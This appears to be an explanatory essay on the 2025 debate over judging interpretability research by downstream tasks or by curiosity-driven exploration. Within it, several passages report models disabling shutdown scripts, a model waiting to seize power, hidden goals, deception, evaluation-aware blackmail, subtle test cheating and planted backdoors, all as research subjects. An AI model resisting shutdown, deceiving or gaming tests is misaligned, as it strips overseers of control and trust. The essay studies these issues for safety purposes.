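# Defenses of curiosity-driven basic science against task-grounded interpretability

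## What interpretability research is and how its results are judged

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the learned programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers don't write the procedures a network follows. They choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic process adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs are good. The resulting system works, but nobody knows in detail how. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. People set the conditions, but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Much of the interest in the field comes from AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A model may behave well in tests for reasons that will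 not hold elsewhere, and its outputs alone may not reveal this.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to direct and judge their work. Some want to tie it to measurable tasks outside interpretability, such as finding a goal that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. Others defend exploratory research, in which researchers investigate whatever looks puzzling next, or ambitious reverse engineering, which tries to explain fully, in human terms, how a network computes its outputs.

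### Inside a network

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, tiny by present standards. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose to study this behavior because it follows a simple rule, which is to give the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

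The model's weights are 124 million numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every sentence. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input, so they change when Susan replaces Mary. At each word, GPT-2 small passes a list of 768 activations through twelve layers, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Every layer contains twelve attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words in the sentence to later ones.

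A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally, such as "this name has already occurred". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons (the network's individual units). A single neuron can respond to more than one feature. In the image classifier they studied, one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called the underlying phenomenon superposition, in which the network spreads a feature across many neurons, presumably to represent more features than it has neurons.

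A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the name completion, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on where it occurs. A second group uses that signal to turn the attention of a third group, the "name movers", away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

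Probes and steering vectors are simpler tools. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect some property. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, trained one on the 768 activations at GPT-2 small's eighth layer to predict whether the model would get a name completion wrong. It scored 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change what the model does. A researcher can make one by running the model on two contrasting prompts, say one whose answer is Mary and one whose answer is John, and subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. Adding that difference in later runs may push the model toward Mary, even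 if the researcher doesn't know how the model picks a name.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, each *f* is the strength with which that entry is active (zero, for most entries on most words), and *b* is a constant offset. In one common version, training minimizes

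‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term penalizes the use of many entries at once. The autoencoder that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used has 24,576 entries for GPT-2 small's 768 activations. People, or another language model, then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The hope is that the entries are the network's real features.

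### Three ways to judge a result

The most direct way to judge such findings is to inspect the structure and see whether it makes sense. Wang and colleagues found that the name-mover heads attend mostly to the correct name. They then tested whether these heads copy names in general, and the name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how the image classifier detects curves, then reimplemented the procedure by setting weights by hand.

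Inspection can also produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched for autoencoder features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed at the name completion. The strongest was labeled "cryptographic keys", and it was active almost only when the object being given in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of the 45 sentences with that object and on 7.5% of the others. A plausible explanation is that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys, and that this interferes with its processing of the names. If so, removing the feature's contribution from the activations should have raised accuracy on the keys sentences, but when they removed it, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

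Internal metrics are a stricter standard because they compare an explanation with the network's own computation. The usual metric is reconstruction error for a sparse autoencoder and faithfulness for a circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the computation the model performs, and it is usually tested by ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but erases the information about which name appears twice. They then measured how far the model's raw output score for the right name still exceeded its score for the wrong one. The difference was 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit alone retained 87% of it.

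The same paper contains good reasons to doubt that this is close to a full explanation. A cruder circuit that left out several groups of heads was about as faithful. When the team disabled all the name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Completeness, a harder test, checks whether the circuit and the whole model respond alike when both lose the same parts. Random removals suggested that they do, but a targeted search found removals after which the two differed by 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference.

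The score also depends on the ablation method, which is how researchers remove parts of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies, found that no two used the same ablation method, and showed that small, seemingly reasonable changes in method often shift the scores considerably. Faithfulness scores can also exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one circuit, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the expected answer about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did.

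The remaining standard is a downstream task, a problem outside interpretability on which a method can succeed or fail. Wang and colleagues also tried this, using their circuit to make a correct and slightly surprising prediction about the model's behavior. Because the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they expected more errors on sentences that repeat both names. When they inserted remarks such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the remark repeated John's name instead, so the added length did not cause the errors.

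They conceded, however, that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. This is why a task needs a baseline, a simple method that a new method must beat. For predicting failures on the name completion, the baseline was the plain probe on raw activations, which scored 0.929. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 0.927 using the 100 autoencoder features that best separated failures from successes. Judged by the task, the dictionary of 24,576 features did not improve on the baseline. It did supply readable labels, which help anyone who judges by inspection, although here the most prominent label pointed to a false explanation.

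### Choosing experiments and validating them

"Research should be grounded in tasks" can be advice about how to choose the next experiment or a rule about what should count as evidence. People on both sides treat these as the same claim, but one can accept either without the other.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that set off the present dispute, distinguishes how research is guided from how its results are judged. It relies on proxy tasks, which are downstream tasks on today's models, chosen because success should indicate progress on some problem with future models. In what the post calls focused projects, researchers use the proxy task both to guide the work and to judge it. In exploratory projects, they follow their curiosity for a limited period (the team aims for two weeks) and then use a proxy task to check the results. Jack Lindsey,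 who leads a small team at Anthropic, also favors choosing experiments out of curiosity, according to the post. He finds objective tasks useful as a final validation but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a crisp goal before it produced anything that could be tested on a task.

The defenders differ from one another in the same way. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) is almost entirely about which questions researchers ask. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao wants close measurement and frequent feedback as much as Google DeepMind does, but he would get them from internal metrics such as faithfulness.

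On the question of evidence, the distance between the camps is smaller than it looks. Olah and colleagues held that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change. Google DeepMind accepts a prediction of this kind as a proxy task, on the condition that the validation is not phrased purely in interpretability's own concepts. In the name-completion study, the sentences that tripped the model up would meet that condition and the 87% faithfulness score would not. (The team has a separate complaint about models as small as GPT-2, which is that their quirks may not generalize to frontier systems.)

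### From 2020 to December 2025

Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020, while working at OpenAI. They observed that interpretability had no shared way to evaluate results. Researchers from machine learning tended to want a benchmark, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. *Zoom In* proposed a third model, natural science, in which researchers study a network somewhat as biologists study an organism and make claims that experiments could refute. Olah and colleagues thought the field had focused so much on whether methods were useful that it neglected whether their findings were true.

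Olah and Amodei left to start Anthropic, where they began applying the approach to language models in 2021. The research group Redwood Research published the name-completion circuit in November 2022. Sparse autoencoders spread after Anthropic applied them to a small language model in 2023, and in 2024 Google DeepMind released a large public set for its Gemma 2 models. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the same year, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He says the field had by then grown to include teams at several major AI companies, startups, nonprofits, academics and independent researchers.

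The argument over tasks was already under way in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from soon after Anthropic's first autoencoder results. A skeptical participant wanted researchers to do something useful with their methods and compare the results with other approaches. The skeptic worried about internal metrics because GPT-2 small already achieves most of what GPT-4 does when measured by average success at predicting text. On a rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and might miss everything that made GPT-4 worth worrying about. The other participant doubted that 99% was necessary, since explaining an important part of a behavior could be enough.

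In January 2025 the field could still produce a joint agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its authors came from more than a dozen organizations and included David Bau of Northeastern University and Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In the following months, Nanda's team was disappointed by sparse autoencoders after spending much of 2024 on them. It had expected probes built on them to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not, and the team moved its effort elsewhere. That spring Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

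On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering in favor of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published his essay on 5 December as a personal opinion. Bau published his on 9 December, adapting it from a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where he had been invited to respond to Nanda. By 18 December, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* described a debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, in which both sides were right about something important but also missed something.

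That two-way label leaves out Bau, and the case against task-grounding is better divided into three defenses. The first is that a young field has to explore before it can know what is worth measuring. The second is that task-grounding favors shallow methods, such as prompting, probes and steering vectors, which can succeed without explaining how the model works. The third and most ambitious is that only full reverse engineering could give strong assurance about how a model will behave on untested inputs.

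## The case for judging interpretability by tasks

The criticism behind this dispute predates the December 2025 post. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a series of posts called the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the argument that weak evaluation was holding back progress toward practical tools. Casper and others later organized a competition that shows what stronger evaluation might look like. They used image classifiers with planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. People had a detection rate of 49% with tools that synthesize images to show what a network responds to, significantly better than with attribution methods that work from existing data. Because the organizers knew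 what the backdoors were, a tool that produced attractive but misleading pictures would have scored badly.

### Success as evidence

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made the fullest argument in 2025 for treating success on a task as evidence. He worries that an interpretability finding may be an illusion, or true but unimportant. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. These maps looked convincing until Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that an untrained network with random weights produced maps that looked just as good.

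He uses neuroscience to illustrate how research can be unimportant. He assumes its findings are mostly real, but as far as he knows, it has never produced a truth serum that works better than alcohol. An outsider can't easily tell whether neuroscientists are a few insights away from one or much further.

Marks proposes that researchers apply their findings to downstream tasks and beat baselines that don't rely on interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies as such a task, but finding the circuit for a behavior doesn't, because by definition only interpretability could succeed at it. For honesty, the competing methods would include telling the model to be honest, putting examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the same examples. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and a finding that lets researchers do something nobody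 else can do is less likely to be trivial.

Marks wants more interpretability researchers to work this way, but not all of them. He accepts toy problems that don't occur in practice, because the point of the demonstration is to validate the insight. The method only has to win what he calls a fair fight, against alternatives that work under the same restrictions on data and access.

Marks's own work shows that a win on a task can lose most of its value as evidence when someone thinks of a better baseline. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier that could tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier trained on it learned to detect gender. Their technique, SHIFT, identified the units in the model that seemed related to gender and removed them, which left a classifier that worked for profession.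 At the time, they could think of only one reasonable baseline. Marks later learned of another, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training, which is competitive with SHIFT. He now says he'll worry that SHIFT is just an elaborate way of deleting words until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

### Problems that ordinary training can't fix

Marks (2025), in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, also thinks interpretability will usually do worse than standard machine learning on problems that are visible in a model's inputs and outputs, such as flattering users or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Standard machine learning is very good at training away bad behavior that developers can produce and recognize. He is therefore skeptical of much work on steering vectors, including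 attempts to use them against flattery.

He looks instead for cases where something prevents developers from judging the outputs or collecting the right data. A model that writes code might cheat on its tests too subtly for reviewers to notice, while its activations still encode the fact that it cheated. Or if all the chest x-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognize the hospital, and collecting better data could require moving sick patients.

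The hardest case Marks considers is a model that behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. It may act exactly like a model with good intentions on every input the testers can devise. He cites a 2025 auditing exercise as a modest proof of concept that examining a model's internals could help. The model in that exercise had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Interpretability techniques could reveal that the habits were linked, because the model was thinking about what reward models (automatic graders used in training) tend to score highly. But he adds that some techniques that used only the model's behavior also worked well.

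Marks starts with a set of tools and looks for problems that suit them, which he acknowledges is a little odd. He also counts a technique as interpretability only if it relies on human understanding of a model's internal computation, which excludes probes used purely as detectors. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind credits Casper and Marks among its forerunners, but it starts from the problem and accepts any method that works, including methods that don't use the model's internals.

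### From a goal to a task

In the team's program, a focused project begins with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) go well. The researchers use this to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would be a real step toward that outcome. Because the North Star usually concerns future models, they also need a proxy task. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star.

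Suppose the theory of change is to catch AI systems that scheme against their developers. One possible North Star is the ability to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. A suitable proxy task is to train a model to have a known goal and see whether researchers who haven't been told the goal can find it. Another North Star is the ability to detect deception, and one proxy task for it is to catch present models when they lie about having faked a test. The team has doubts about this task because someone must first establish that the examples really are deception.

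Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang carried out a project of this kind under the team's supervision. Their North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, they put such a cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they settled on removing directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in general, so that it acts against its developers' intentions in unrelated situations. Marks reports that models trained with the technique still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the usual way.

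Once there is a task, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving a series of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. They never needed to examine the activations. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with this clarification, so the explanation may not carry over to other models.)

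The team says it no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. It still wants new methods, but only after the standard ones have fallen short on a task worth solving. It does not object to complexity itself and would welcome a complicated product of reverse engineering that verifiably worked.

Exploratory projects start from a setting instead of a goal. The team suggests settings that resemble important aspects of future systems and are likely to contain something interesting, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception. It also advises researchers to stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. If they reach the time limit without a task to validate their findings, the team advises extending it at most once.

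In an exploratory project, which the team describes in simplified form, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models made similar predictions at most words. They differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. When given the word "Wait", the base model was fairly good at reconsidering. Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that it already had the ability but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack, which they triggered with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They chose this task only after forming the hypothesis, which the team allows.

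### What counts as a task

For a project that aims at understanding, Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a task and doesn't require a benchmark. If researchers think they know why a model acts deceptively, they can predict that a particular small change to the prompt will stop it. If they think a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, they can predict that removing that direction should make the model comply. The team requires comparison with baselines mainly when the contribution is a method.

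The team's reason for excluding validation in interpretability's own concepts is clearest when they compare two pieces of evidence about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The weaker evidence is that an autoencoder feature affects the model's output and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent this awareness. The stronger evidence is that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation makes the model blackmail more often. You can observe that increase without trusting the feature or its label, but you have to trust both to accept the weaker evidence. A wrong label can look plausible, as the "cryptographic keys" label for a feature in GPT-2 small did.

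The team would judge ambitious reverse engineering the same way, by how much it helps with tasks and not by approximation error. A perfect reconstruction of the activations would be wonderful, but the team doesn't know what it means to reduce the error without eliminating it, or how small the error would have to be for an explanation to be useful. This view comes mainly from its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team also sees obstacles to full reverse engineering, such as the way networks compensate for damage, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did, and the added complexity of models that use tools over many steps. It doesn't want such research to stop, and describes it as one bet among several.

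This broad definition makes the standard easier to meet, but a correct prediction is better evidence that an insight is true than that it matters. The team gives this as a reason for pairing the task with a North Star. It also concedes that some predictions are trivial. For example, there are many ways to find a steering vector that changes how often a model says "I don't know", and most would reveal little about why it does so. Researchers who use tasks therefore still have to judge which predictions are nontrivial and which goals are important.

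The team concedes a lot to curiosity-driven research, which it calls powerful for generating insights. Some critics object that basic science has heavier tails, meaning that a few discoveries nobody could have planned account for much of its value. The team replies, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much priority such work deserves, but they agree that ideally some fraction of the field should pursue it. They ask for a shift toward pragmatism because they think curiosity-driven research is over-supplied. They also accept longer time limits for work that is slow to give results, such as designing new architectures, and think Lindsey's team has good reasons to relax the rules, since it gets early access to new models and has shown good research taste.

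### How often others use the findings

Orgad and colleagues make a similar case from a mostly academic position. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade such work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well the evidence shows that the action helps. A model-editing method with instructions and measured benefits is high on both, while a paper that says its results "could inform safety research" is low on concreteness.

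Orgad and colleagues rate the name-completion circuit low on both dimensions, along with a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues that described some layers of a language model as a kind of memory. Yet the 2021 paper helped motivate later methods for editing what models know, which rank high on both. The first editing method cited by Orgad and colleagues appeared in 2022. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as final, and Orgad and colleagues don't. They call exploratory work imperative and tell Bau they don't disagree with him about its value. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible.

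Their standard is also broader than Google DeepMind's. Besides safety, they count better performance, medical decisions and regulation. They keep faithfulness as one of their criteria, provided researchers test it by intervening on the model.

Their evidence on use is weaker than their argument. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who explicitly called them insufficiently actionable. Most submissions drew no such complaint, and the figure records reviewers' opinions rather than whether anyone later used the work.

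Orgad and colleagues also cite *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the field's influence is mainly conceptual, but that study's own conclusion is considerably more favorable. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences on language technology, covering 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 people in that field. Among papers from outside interpretability and analysis that drew heavily on the field's most cited work, over 33% proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most cited outside papers were not highly influenced by any such work. Most survey respondents thought progress would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible.

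These numbers suggest that other researchers do use the findings, though the most influential models and methods mostly don't depend on them. They are weak evidence about circuits or autoencoders in particular, because Mosbach and colleagues defined the subfield broadly enough to include datasets for measuring stereotypes. A narrow definition can bias the count the other way. In *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, Potts (2025) objects to skeptics who place any step that improves a model outside interpretability, a definition under which the field could never show that it had improved anything.

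### Ten years and faster feedback

Google DeepMind says its approach depends partly on the belief that research should produce benefits within about ten years. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and it especially values work that would be ready by then because it considers those scenarios the most important to influence. Someone confident that AGI is much further away has less reason to share this urgency.

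The team also believes that researchers make more progress for the same effort when they get feedback. It would hold this view even if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects long-term progress to break down into shorter steps that researchers can check. A scientist who simply wants to understand networks could drop the North Star and the theory of change, but the team would still want them to test their insights on objective tasks.

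The belief about feedback matters more to this dispute because it applies even to people with long timelines and no particular interest in safety. It rests mostly on the team's own experience. The team's members think they would have progressed much faster on sparse autoencoders if they had measured themselves on proxy tasks, and they found a later study of training transcripts much less productive before they had a North Star in mind. These are informed judgments, but nobody ran the same project both ways. Even if the belief is right, the feedback doesn't have to come from tasks. Gao would get it from internal metrics, so the team's case also requires that success on tasks be a better sign of real progress than improvement in those metrics.

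## The case for exploring before measuring

One defense of exploring before measuring, which predates the dispute over task-grounded interpretability, is that the field is young. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that metrics can easily mislead people in a new science. They observe that new sciences are rare, so nearly all researchers train in mature fields and pick up habits suited to those fields. Young fields often begin with qualitative observations. Biologists discovered cells many decades before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research, and scientists recorded spectral lines long before Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons.

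As a set of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. In a young field, researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to compare.
2. A single number can separate hypotheses only when there are few of them and researchers understand what the number measures.
3. A metric chosen early is therefore likely to mislead, however carefully researchers measure it.
4. Detailed observations can suggest hypotheses nobody had considered, and some are striking enough to trust without a metric.
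5. Interpretability is a young field of this kind.

Olah and Jermyn conclude that researchers should treat qualitative results as first-class evidence and keep returning to them. They accept measurement, but want researchers to base metrics on close observation and be skeptical of them at first.

### What a single number can hide

Their example of missing hypotheses is the source of the Sun's energy. A physicist in the 1800s could compare chemical burning with slow gravitational contraction, and contraction would win because it could power the Sun for much longer. But comparing the two would never have led the physicist to nuclear fusion. Physicists who study gravitational waves today, by contrast, can test general relativity against a named rival because they have good reason to think the truth is among a few known theories.

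Olah and Jermyn use Anscombe's quartet, which the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973, to show how much a number can leave out. The quartet consists of four sets of eleven points. In every set, *x* has a mean of 9 and a variance of 11, *y* has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.12, and their correlation is about 0.82. The best-fitting straight line is also the same, *y* = 3.00 + 0.50*x*.

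When you plot the points, the sets look nothing alike. The first is a loose scatter around the line, as you would expect from the numbers. The second is a smooth curve that rises and then bends down. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line, with a slope of about 0.35, and a single point far above them tilts the fit. In the fourth, ten points share the same *x* value of 8, and one point at *x* = 19 accounts for the entire slope. Error bars on the correlation wouldn't reveal these differences, because the mistake is relying on the correlation at all.

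Olah and Jermyn see this mistake in some interpretability papers, where researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it with great care without checking the claim. They also cite their own work, where a change to sparse autoencoder training looked good on summary statistics until they inspected the features. Miller and colleagues found unstable faithfulness scores, which support the same worry. Olah and Jermyn suspect that summary statistics remain popular partly because they fit into standard plots, and partly because presenting a standard plot always safely counts as doing science.

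So far, this argument against internal metrics doesn't count against downstream tasks. Google DeepMind also distrusts these metrics and gave up on reconstruction error for similar reasons. As written, the argument is at least as much of a problem for Gao, who wants to use such metrics to guide ambitious reverse engineering. To make it an argument against tasks, a defender of curiosity-driven science has to add that task scores mislead in the same way.

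Benchmark tasks can sometimes mislead researchers, as the Google DeepMind team warns. A lie detector that only recognizes explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. But people can understand a task score, unlike an internal metric, without a settled theory of networks. They know what it means to find a hidden goal even if they disagree about what a feature is. The score usually doesn't lead to a new hypothesis, though, because a failure has too many possible explanations. The case for exploring first is therefore fairly strong as advice about choosing experiments, but much weaker as a reason to leave the results unvalidated.

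### When to trust an observation

Researchers who set metrics aside need another way to tell a discovery from an illusion. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for "the signal of structure", a pattern that is too complex to be noise and that neither the measuring method nor any other outside source could have produced. Such a pattern must come from the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

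Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells show structure too elaborate to be an accident. A lens can distort an image, but it can't fill a slice of cork with rows of tiny compartments. Cherry-picking does little harm in such a case, because the cells would be just as real if Hooke had left out hundreds of dull specimens. Olah and Jermyn describe checking for such structure as an informal counterpart to testing for statistical significance. In an ordinary significance test, a researcher states a hypothesis and compares it with chance. Here the researcher notices a pattern that nobody predicted and that is too intricate for chance to be a serious explanation. Olah and Jermyn think the weights between curve detectors in an image classifier pass this test easily, although people may still argue about what the pattern means.

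The important caveat is that the striking structure in some saliency maps, Marks's example of an illusion, may come from the image and reveal nothing about the network. A map made from a photograph of a dog may look like a dog mostly because the photograph does. Olah and Jermyn conclude only that researchers need some other argument or experiment before trusting the maps, not that the maps are worthless. Adebayo and colleagues ran such an experiment on an untrained network.

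This caveat applies to much of interpretability research. Researchers usually study a network together with an input, so a pattern they find may come from structure in the text. It may also come from a sparse autoencoder, whose training rewards a particular kind of pattern. Researchers have to rule out these less interesting explanations, which often takes a controlled experiment.

An observation can also pass the test and still mislead. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small followed a real pattern in the model's errors, but the explanation it suggested was wrong, and it took an intervention to find that out. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". The signal of structure also doesn't address Marks's other worry, that a finding may be true but unimportant.

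### Bau and Galileo

Bau defends curiosity for different reasons, based on what he thinks interpretability is for. He divides his lab's research into three purposes. One is adversarial: detecting when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, in effect a lie detector. He calls this the most pragmatic purpose and expects more of it. Another is empowerment, or helping people understand a world full of intelligent machines. He considers this the most important purpose and thinks the field neglects it. His example is a team led by Lisa Schut that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

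The remaining purpose, which he set out to defend at NeurIPS, is scientific. He argues that humans were the only clear example of rational thought until recently, and that neural networks are another. Researchers can take these networks apart and inspect every calculation. He thinks this turns old philosophical questions about belief, meaning and agency into scientific ones, and that people should pursue them even without a practical reason.

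He illustrates this with the telescope. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, an obviously useful product. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in June 1609, built his own within days, and soon improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators, who saw the military value, doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no military use, and found moons around Jupiter.

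A reader named Davi liked the essay but objected that it made Galileo sound idly curious. Davi wrote that Galileo had been thinking for years about the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, replying that some questions matter more than others and that he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". He revised the essay to explain Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes around the Sun.

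Galileo had a definite question with a short list of possible answers, and some of what he saw could decide between them. He later observed that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's Earth-centered system didn't allow. Olah and Jermyn describe a different situation, in which researchers don't know which hypotheses to compare. Galileo is still a good example of someone who made a great discovery without a practical goal. His example counts against requiring every project to have a North Star, but Google DeepMind already accepts that people who simply want to understand networks have less use for one. It is also compatible with making predictions that other people can check, which Galileo's followers did with enthusiasm.

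Much of this disagreement is about values. Someone who prioritizes preventing harm from AGI could agree with everything Bau says about the importance of understanding thought and still prefer that most safety researchers work on something else.

### Breakthroughs and theories of change

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, commented on Google DeepMind's post that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and benefits within ten years probably steers people away from important discoveries. He also offered what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then to imagine them doing so before they had invented the theory.

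Rohin Shah, whom the Google DeepMind team credits with shaping its views, answered that "the vast, vast majority of progress" comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticizing, so anyone who thinks they can substantially reduce the risk from AI should lean toward them. Ngo had called these approaches "marginalist" but came to regret the word because it covered both work aimed at persuading politicians and engineering work on making models safer. He wanted more science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Shah kept his position but noted that "engineering", as they were now using it, included much of what most people call science.

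Shah and Ngo could both be right about history, since most progress may be incremental while a few breakthroughs account for much of its value. But they disagree about AI safety, where Shah expects incremental work to reduce risk substantially and Ngo thinks its success depends too much on luck. Interpretability is among the few kinds of safety research that seem robustly good to Ngo, and he worries that the pragmatic version will drift away from what makes it good.

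Newton is also a convenient example. He spent years pursuing alchemy with the same curiosity, and most people who devoted their lives to unproductive puzzles never became famous. The Google DeepMind team similarly says that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with it. Its two-week limit can serve as a check-in, after which researchers may continue. They can also stay with one hard problem and try a new approach every two weeks. A commenter suggested a further exception for people who can't find a proxy task, as long as they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing.

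Another commenter was more worried about curiosity itself, writing that it was the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, so it also "got humanity into its current mess". Ngo replied that AI researchers in the first decades were trying to understand cognition, and that with the rise of deep learning, researchers put this aside to improve more easily measured results. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight. He proposed checking whether many researchers stayed away from deep learning because it offered no insight into cognition. He suspected that they did, but he hadn't looked it up.

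Even if Ngo is right about the past, discoveries about networks can help people build more powerful ones. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases of this as successes. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of language model. Someone who wants AI progress to slow down would consider that a drawback. Curious researchers therefore have a reason to think about consequences, as the commenter wanted, but so do task-driven researchers whose work improves models.

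### Would good science have beaten a baseline?

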